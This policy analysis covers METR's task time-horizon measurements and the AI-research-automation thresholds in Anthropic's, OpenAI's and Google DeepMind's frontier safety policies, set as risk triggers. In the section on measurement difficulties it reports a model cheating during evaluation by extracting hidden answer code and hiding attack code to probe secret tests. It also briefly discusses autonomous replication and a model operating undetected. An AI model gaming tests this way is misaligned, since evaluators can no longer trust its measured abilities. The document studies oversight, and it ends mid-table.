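METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI model. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours.

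According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these figures probably overstate how long an expert would take, because the people tested know nothing about the project beforehand. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers.

Next, METR connects the model to software that lets it use tools and has it attempt each task six times. An automatic scorer marks every attempt as a success or a failure, and people review the attempts in which the model may have cheated. This usually takes at least one to two weeks. The model's working time does not affect the result. Models typically finish several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a model works for two hours.

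METR then fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that capability indices use, to the model's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task with a human time of t minutes. A higher α means a better chance at every length, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. The horizon at a success rate q is the value of t at which p equals q:

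horizon at q = 2^((α − ln(q / (1 − q))) / β)

At 50% the logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). For example, a hypothetical model with α = 4 and β = 0.5 has a 50% horizon of 2⁸, or 256 minutes, but an 80% horizon of only about 37 minutes.

A model with a 50% success rate can still succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

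### The tasks and their revision

The tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems; HCAST, a broader set that also covers software and cybersecurity; and a group of very short software tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or they were easy to game. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these and used estimates for the rest.

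The revision changed the horizons of models that had not themselves changed.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | New 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 58 to 170 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Under a rule with a three-hour threshold, GPT-5 would have risen above the threshold because METR revised its test. METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different quantity. A law that used the task horizon would have to specify a version of the test suite, and that version would soon be too easy.

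Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%.

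An error of 2.3 times in a measured time horizon matters much more for enforcing a threshold than for forecasting progress. Under Time Horizon 1.1, horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, such an error equals about five months of progress, so a regulator could trigger a duty five months too early or too late without knowing it.

Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time overall but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold inside the flat range would separate models that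 differ very little. Current frontier models are far above this range, but very long tasks could have the same problem, and there are too few measurements of them to tell.

### Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a trigger based on task length as well as its effective-compute rule. Anthropic said it would treat the ability to do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks autonomously as a checkpoint. It saw this ability as a step towards automating AI research and towards other capabilities that might need similar attention, such as autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to new computers and keeps itself running.

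By the time a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop most attackers other than sophisticated states from stealing a model. It also committed to publish a progress update and to begin testing for its full AI research threshold and for any additional risks. Reaching the checkpoint did not in itself require Anthropic to delay or restrict a model.

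The commitment to test for additional risks made this more of a catch-all trigger than most thresholds in company policies, because it called for an inquiry beyond the dangers already named. But the policy did not quantify "a wide range" of tasks or say how to conduct that inquiry. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 5.3 hours (interval 2.8 to 12.2 hours), near the middle of Anthropic's range. Since it completed only about half of five-hour tasks, someone could argue either that it had reached the checkpoint or that it had not.

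Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Opus 4 had a horizon of only 101 minutes on METR's revised figures, so a danger on the hazard list prompted the safeguards before the general trigger would have.

Anthropic dropped the checkpoint when it rewrote the policy in 2026. The version in effect since July instead bases its AI research threshold on how fast capabilities are advancing (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The old range would not have been useful for long, because at a doubling time of 131 days, the longest horizon goes from two hours to eight in less than nine months.

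### When models outgrow the tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Once models could do most of those, the upper end of each estimate depended on a small number of long tasks, many without measured human completion times.

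METR first estimated the task horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 14.5 hours (akimakimov, 2026, *AGI Progress Journal*). In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. The 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) is far wider than that correction. In a comment reported by Understanding AI, METR's David Rein insisted that METR's warnings about noise in the estimate were serious.

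In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

How much this matters depends on where the threshold is. The whole interval for Mythos Preview is above eight hours, so METR's results would show that it had crossed an eight-hour threshold, but not whether it had crossed a 24-hour one. The interval for Opus 4.6 includes both thresholds. A saturated test can still confirm that a very strong model is above a low threshold, but regulators will generally want higher thresholds as models improve.

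METR then turned to smaller sets of harder tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It thought the results were consistent with progress at about the usual rate. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, relying mainly on that contest and on information from Anthropic. A regulator can use these informed judgements, but cannot directly apply a legal threshold in hours to them.

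Cheating also makes the horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) began measuring the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid attack code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. Counting them as failures could understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly without the shortcut, but counting them as successes would give it credit for work it had not done. A developer whose model was close to a threshold would have an incentive to count them as failures.

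On November 20, 2026, METR published a new suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The new suite again leaves some room to measure longer horizons, but most of its human completion times are estimates. Timing enough people on week-long tasks would be slow and expensive, and more so with each doubling of the horizon.

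A doubling time of 3.6 months amounts to growth of about tenfold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* had already calculated about the same rate from Time Horizon 1.1, up from about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on compute, but there was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026.

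Rapid growth makes it hard to choose a threshold in advance. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called these forecasts much too conservative. Legislation usually takes longer than seven weeks to pass. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week, or about 40 hours, was near the top of the forecast range, although it was measured on a different set of tasks.

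### The choice of success rate

METR reports horizons at 50% and 80% success rates, and the two can rank models differently. In published figures, Claude Opus 4.6 has a longer 50% horizon than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (about 12 hours versus 6.4) but a shorter 80% horizon (about 70 minutes versus 90).

The two horizons are enough to determine each model's curve, and the next table shows the success rates that follow from them.

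| Human time of the task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 87% | 92% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 75% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 45% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 29% |

The curves cross at a little over two hours. Gemini 3.1 Pro is more likely to succeed on shorter tasks, and Opus 4.6 on longer ones.

Opus 4.6 would meet an eight-hour threshold at 50% success, but Gemini 3.1 Pro would not. The opposite would be true of an 80-minute threshold at 80% success. Opus 4.6 is above Anthropic's old range of two to eight hours at 50% success but below it at 80%.

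The difference in order may partly be an artefact of the method. METR fits a separate slope, β, for each model. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version with one slope shared by all models predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. If the slopes are equal, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so both horizons rank the models in the same order. The better predictions from a shared slope are a reason not to build a rule around a small difference between 80% horizons, though they do not prove that models are equally reliable.

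The right success rate also depends on the danger. An attacker who can check the result and try again needs only an occasional success, so for some kinds of hacking even a 50% horizon could understate the threat. A 99% horizon would be more informative about a model trying to operate undetected for weeks, because one mistake could expose it. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, since estimating it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. Whoever sets a trigger for unlisted dangers has to choose a success rate without knowing which kind of danger will arise, and a low rate is the more cautious choice.

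### Other kinds of work

METR measures time horizons almost entirely on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for other work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, using less detailed data. It found similar exponential growth in these domains, but the horizons themselves differed widely. Leading models had horizons of an hour or more on many coding and reasoning benchmarks, but about two minutes on tests of operating a computer. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

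The similar growth across domains suggests that progress in one usually comes with progress in others, which supports using the software horizon as a proxy for general capability. But because the levels differ, the software horizon cannot show what a model can do in other domains. For example, two models with a 12-hour software horizon could have quite different horizons in laboratory planning, and a threshold based on the software horizon would not distinguish between them.

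Most jobs are also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and results a computer can check. METR found that models did worse on its messier tasks, and that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

The November suite includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR staff scored them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. METR still rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from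 Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capability index.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between tests and real work is enormous. Naam uses data on employees' use of AI at Google and OpenAI, with the OpenAI data taken from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Naam estimates that the horizon for real work at an 80% success rate is about 9 minutes inside Google and, after an adjustment, about 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively.

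The direction of this result is credible, since OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. The size of the gap is less certain. For the METR side, Naam converted capability index scores into horizons instead of using direct measurements. Employees also know their own projects well, so a task that takes one of them 15 minutes might take a newcomer several hours, and METR's human times are closer to a newcomer's. Some tasks employees give to AI may be impossible for anyone, which would further shorten the horizon for real work.

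If the worry is a model that can run a company or a laboratory by itself, the gap in performance between tidy and messy work mainly means that the trigger would give false alarms. The gap is less reassuring if the worry is an attacker, who can often choose a target where success is easy to check. An exploit either gives access to the system or fails, and the attacker does not have to satisfy a manager, follow a style guide or coordinate with colleagues.

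### Long projects and short answers

A task horizon is most relevant to dangers that require a model to work for a long time without human help. To replicate autonomously, for example, a model would have to get money or steal access to computers, copy itself, set up the software it runs on, and recover when something fails. Each step depends on the results of earlier ones, and one unnoticed mistake can ruin the whole attempt. The same is true of long cyberattacks and sustained sabotage inside a company, and it would be true of any unlisted danger in which a model pursued a harmful project over days or weeks. Measuring the task horizon is therefore more useful for this group of dangers than a test for any one of them.

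Other dangers need only a short exchange. A person trying to make a biological weapon might do months of work and ask a model for help with a few difficult steps. A model with a short horizon could still provide that help. A persuasive conversation may last only minutes. The biological design models discussed earlier produce a sequence in a single step, and many would have no measured horizon because they cannot attempt METR's tasks.

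METR measures a task's length by the working time a human would need, so a task with a short answer can still be long. For example, an expert might need a year to find a flaw in a widely used encryption method but only a page to explain it. A model that found such a flaw would in principle have shown a very long horizon, but METR's results would reflect this ability only if the test suite contained similar problems.

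Task-horizon length also doesn't capture harm from volume. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the work is easy to divide among many people or many copies of a model. That makes sense for measuring capability, but many harms consist of short tasks repeated on a huge scale. Sending one person a convincing fraudulent message takes minutes, and a model that can do it can send millions without having a longer horizon.

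People can also break a long project into parts that a model can manage. A skilled hacker might use a model with a one-hour horizon to complete a week-long attack by checking each stage and correcting the model's mistakes. That model would fall below a horizon threshold set for autonomous attacks. A later model that could manage the stages by itself would cross the threshold, and people without the hacker's skill could then carry out the same attack.

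## Automation of AI research as a trigger

In October 2024, Anthropic first set a threshold for AI systems doing the work of the people who build them. It kept this threshold when it later dropped its two-to-eight-hour checkpoint. The threshold has two roles in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

The hazard list includes AI research automation as a danger in itself. If models could do most of the work of improving models, every ability would develop faster, including the dangerous ones. Anthropic writes that all the other threats in its policy "(and more)" could then develop very quickly. Testers and governments would have less time to examine each model before the next arrived.

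The threshold also uses AI research as a proxy for research in other fields. It covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, and Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now the company tests only for AI research, because it expects models to be strong there and finds that field easier to assess. The reasoning is that a model that cannot automate AI research probably cannot automate weapons research either. The same inference would cover an unlisted danger that came out of a large research effort, but it holds only if AI research is among the first fields that models automate.

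### How Anthropic's definition changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication rather than AI research. In October 2024 Anthropic demoted that threshold to a checkpoint and added one for AI research. A model could cross the new threshold by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. In March 2025 Anthropic split the two criteria into separate levels with different safeguards.

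The policy at that time measured acceleration in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the world's most capable model had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Acceleration would count as dramatic if one year brought as much growth as two years at that rate, which is 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold. The policy rounded this to 1,000.

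Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, has two conditions, and meeting either one is enough:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
- AI capabilities advance, or seem set to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

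Replacing the whole research staff is a much higher bar than replacing one entry-level researcher, but the acceleration condition looks easier to meet than before. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling that rate would fit two normal years of progress into one, which is 81-fold growth (9 × 9). At the older estimate of 35-fold growth a year, 81-fold growth would take only about 15 months.

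However, both versions set the threshold at double the normal rate of progress, and the two figures differ because they use different estimates of that rate. Anthropic offers the 9-fold rate only as an illustration. Someone who took 35-fold as the fastest sustained rate before AI helped would get 1,225 again, which is 15 times the new figure. The threshold therefore depends more on the estimate of normal progress than on the change of wording.

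Version 3.4 also covers the case where AI speeds up research while something else slows progress. Suppose that compute stopped growing and AI tools raised the yearly gain in efficiency from 3-fold to 9-fold. Effective compute would still grow 9-fold a year, compared with only 3-fold without the tools. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because it sees little reason to expect acceleration when the overall rate is steady. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at a growing pace. It suits a catch-all trigger less well, because models can also reach dangerous capabilities at a steady pace.

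Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and has reworded it three times in 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the April change clarified that the company meant double the rate of progress, not double the productivity of its researchers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the latest wording harder to parse but acceptable. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or any other leading developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. Such policies were originally meant to have companies agree in advance on what they would do.

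The threshold's wording also affects other commitments, because version 3.4 calls a model "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and the public version omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the fuller version and publish comments on it. Two commitments about competitors also use the term. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, again delaying if necessary. Neither commitment applies to a close race with a careless competitor.

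### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, both from 2025, have comparable thresholds.

| Company | Faster progress | Automated work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier rate, plausibly due in substantial part to AI | Replaces the company's whole research staff |
| OpenAI, "High" | None | Equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant |
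| OpenAI, "Critical" | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A superhuman research scientist |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than historical rates | Replaces any Google team working on better AI, at about the same cost |

OpenAI's Critical level requires far more acceleration than Anthropic's threshold. If a normal year brings 9-fold growth, as in Anthropic's example, progress at five times the normal rate would bring 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, growth a year, compared with 81-fold at double the normal rate. OpenAI's High level, however, could apply long before any model replaces a researcher, and Anthropic has had no similar threshold since it dropped the entry-level test. Google DeepMind gives no figure for acceleration, so its threshold could cover a speed-up well short of a doubling, but outsiders would struggle to show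 that the company had crossed it.

### Research tasks and the unreleased "Model 2"

The most direct way to measure automation is to give a model research tasks and grade the results. Anthropic did this for years, but by the time of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its models had saturated most of the tests. In August, the company published a second risk report, covering models up to July 15. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because models had also saturated its best task-based tests.

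The models still scored differently on one internal test, CoBench, which measures how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5, and 62.8% for a model that Anthropic called only "Model 2". Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor even though Anthropic had described it in June as the most capable model it had trained. A difference of four or five points on this test may therefore mean little, but Model 2 beat the best earlier score by 8 points.

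On Anthropic's version of the general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which is less than six weeks of progress at the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the model's ability, because Anthropic built the model for internal work and may not have given it a full range of general skills. Under a trigger based on the general index, Model 2 would have looked like a routine improvement, although it was a large one in the ability that matters most for AI research.

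Anthropic does not plan to release "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Any trigger that depends on a public release would miss this model, but research automation can be dangerous even if a model is used only inside the company.

### A survey of 16 employees

Opus 4.6 had saturated Anthropic's task tests, so the company needed other evidence that the model could not automate research. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met this threshold, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

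METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, agrees with this argument's conclusion but finds the evidence for it inadequate. METR based its agreement on its tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

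The lowest answer employees could give to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even if everyone chose it, the risk could still have been substantial. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in summaries of these exchanges, but pointed out that questioning only the people who gave worrying answers could bias the result towards low risk. One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model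 fell short. The survey's wording may also have biased the result towards low risk, since employees read that their answers would help rule the threshold in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI helps them. In its randomised trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools are much better now, so the trial doesn't measure their current usefulness. But the gap between the programmers' estimates and the measured result is a reason to distrust surveys on this subject.

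Two of METR's criticisms would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic used AI research as an "early proxy" for research in other fields without explicitly arguing that models would automate AI research first. METR thought they probably would, but wanted evidence. Anthropic also treated the absence of full automation as enough to show low risk. METR described a company in which AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people choose the overall direction. Progress there could be many times faster even though no model has fully replaced the researchers.

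The agreement between the two organisations allowed Anthropic to veto the review, but Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything. METR expected two small corrections to the risk report in response: a clearer account of the employee who had not answered, and the word "modest" added to the description of the software improvements. Those corrections would not address the larger criticisms. The August report went further on one of these criticisms by estimating how much AI was already accelerating research, instead of considering only full automation.

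### How much of the code AI writes

Code output is easier to count than research. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. The August report described the share as a "large majority". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the report also said that research was significantly faster with AI, but probably not yet twice as fast.

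AI can write a high share of code without speeding up research by a similar amount. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the other half still takes as long as before, so the researcher can at most double the number of finished projects. Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses this kind of bottleneck to estimate researchers' speedup from a rise in code output, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions. Researchers can also change what they work on when code takes less time to write. One told METR that the team used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now runs far more of them. Many of those extra experiments may have little value.

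Another weakness of a trigger based on the share of AI-written code is that the share cannot exceed 100%. It therefore barely measures the change from AI writing 90% of the code to AI doing most of the research.

### A bend in the capability index

Anthropic's acceleration condition concerns capabilities themselves, so the obvious place to look for acceleration is the capability index. If AI is speeding up research, the trend in index scores should steepen. To measure this, a researcher picks a date, fits one straight line to the scores of models released before it and another to those released after it, and divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 would mean that the rate of progress has doubled.

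Mythos Preview produced such a bend. Anthropic's system card for the model reported ratios from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on the date chosen (see *Section 2*). A hypothetical example shows why the date matters. Suppose a developer releases a model every two months and each gains 2 points, until one gains 8. If the second line covers only the last two models, it rises four times as fast as the first. If it covers the last four, it rises about 1.9 times as fast. A single strong model can therefore make progress appear to have doubled or quadrupled in speed, and only later models can show whether the change lasts. Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain because most benchmarks in the index were too easy for it.

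Most of that range is above the factor of two in Anthropic's policy, so the decision turned on the cause of the bend. Anthropic attributed it to human research, for four reasons:

- It traced the gains it could identify to advances made by people, after interviewing those involved.
- The index looks backwards. Earlier and weaker models had helped to build Mythos Preview, so its score was no evidence of what Mythos Preview itself could contribute.
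- Staff became about four times as productive with the model, but this did not make progress four times as fast.
- Early claims that AI had made large research contributions did not hold up when Anthropic investigated them.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that outsiders could not check the most important of these, the interviews, because Anthropic did not share the details. The next public model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave some support to the company's view. According to its system card, it was only about 1 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. But this was weak evidence about the company's pace, since Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's strongest model.

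A backward-looking index is reassuring about a single model but raises concern about the trigger. If the index reflects the help that earlier models gave, a company will see the effect of its newest model only after it has built the next one.

### METR's estimate for October 2026

Between August and October 2026, METR investigated the pace of research at Anthropic, with access to staff, training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

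In METR's main analysis, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

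The result depended on unreleased models. With only public models, an observer could still describe the data as a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models make a lasting change more plausible. A regulator without access to them would have only part of the data.

METR also had to separate AI's contribution from other causes. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, a figure it called subjective. If 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI cause a substantial part of the doubling, so a result like this could still meet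 the condition.

In informal polls, staff gave a much larger figure, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra, who works at METR and took no part in the assessment, argues that the two figures may be compatible.

In Anthropic's example of a normal year, compute and efficiency each grow threefold, for ninefold growth overall. Doubling that rate means 81-fold growth in a year. If compute still grows only threefold, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, or 3 × 3 × 3, which is three times its usual pace. Cotra then assumes that progress in methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments, so tripling the pace with the same compute takes 3², or nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10, with a wide margin of error, because easy discoveries run out sooner when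 research goes faster. The result is sensitive to the split between labour and compute. If labour counted for a third instead of half, the answer would be 3³, or 27.

Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably already crossed its acceleration threshold. She quotes Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, which states that the company "may imminently meet" it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. A few days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The group now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately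 slow down.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers accelerate. Disclosure is a particular dilemma for this trigger, since proving that research has sped up often requires revealing the methods responsible.

### Whether models automate AI research first

The proxy role depends on the order in which models automate different fields. There is good reason to expect AI research to be automated early, because its experiments run on computers, its results are often numerical, and AI companies have the staff, data and motive to apply their models to their own work. Biology and chemistry need physical laboratories, where experiments take time however fast the model is.

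But some dangerous research has fewer obstacles than AI research. A model looking for software flaws can test an idea in seconds at little cost, while testing a new training method may require a large and expensive experiment. The events of 2026 fit this pattern. Two months after withholding Mythos Preview over its hacking ability, Anthropic still judged the stronger Mythos 5 to be "well below" its human engineers at AI research, so the danger from automated security research came before the automation of AI research could serve as a warning.

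Dangerous research may also require much less than full automation. Anthropic has a separate threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which a model crosses if it can replace one of the few hundred or so specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. That is a far smaller task than replacing the research staff of an AI company. Anthropic has this threshold because it anticipated the risk. An unlisted field would have no separate threshold, even though a team working in it might also need only one missing expert.

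METR suggested ways to test directly whether models become capable at AI research before other dangerous fields, such as comparing models with human experts in several fields or running trials that measure how much AI helps people in each. If models lagged further behind experts in every other dangerous field than in AI research, AI research ability would be a well-founded proxy for those fields. Researchers cannot run this comparison for a field that nobody has identified as dangerous, but consistent results across many unrelated fields would make it more credible that the same order holds there.

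### Whether the trigger comes too late

This trigger comes late as a catch-all for the dangers of existing models. By August 2026, Anthropic had already acted on the dangers of biological weapons and hacking, but it still had not concluded that any model had crossed the AI research threshold. Both of those dangers were on someone's list of risks. The research threshold would have given no warning of an unlisted danger that appeared at a similar level of capability.

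The evidence also takes time to collect. In its August report, which covered models as of July 15, Anthropic publicly stated that research was "not yet" twice as fast. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public learned this nearly four months after July 15, a period that would bring about eight months of progress at the old pace if research had doubled in speed.

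A lower threshold could give earlier warning. Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter duties. One candidate is a speed-up of 1.5, which in Anthropic's example would mean 27-fold growth a year instead of 81-fold. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests that the company had probably passed that point by October. But METR's other analyses gave estimates as low as 1.1, so the measure might not distinguish such a speed-up from ordinary variation until well after it began. METR also recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs, which might change before the index does.

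This trigger is better timed for dangers in future models. If a developer detects faster research while its current models are still safe, it has some warning that new abilities will soon arrive more quickly, even if nobody can tell which ones. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If the rate of progress doubles, a six-month gap between reports would contain a year of progress at the old rate, and the company would have to report every three months to keep its hazard list as up to date as before.

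## How the triggers have fared against dangers that lists missed

Since 2025, at least five dangers that the leading hazard lists omitted or only partly covered have drawn wide attention. These cases offer a way to test the argument for a catch-all trigger. The same questions apply to each: whether the danger was on the relevant list, whether the model had crossed a general trigger, whether the crossing led anyone to the danger, and what revealed it.

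| Danger | On the list? | Had the model crossed a general trigger? | Did the crossing lead to the danger? | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
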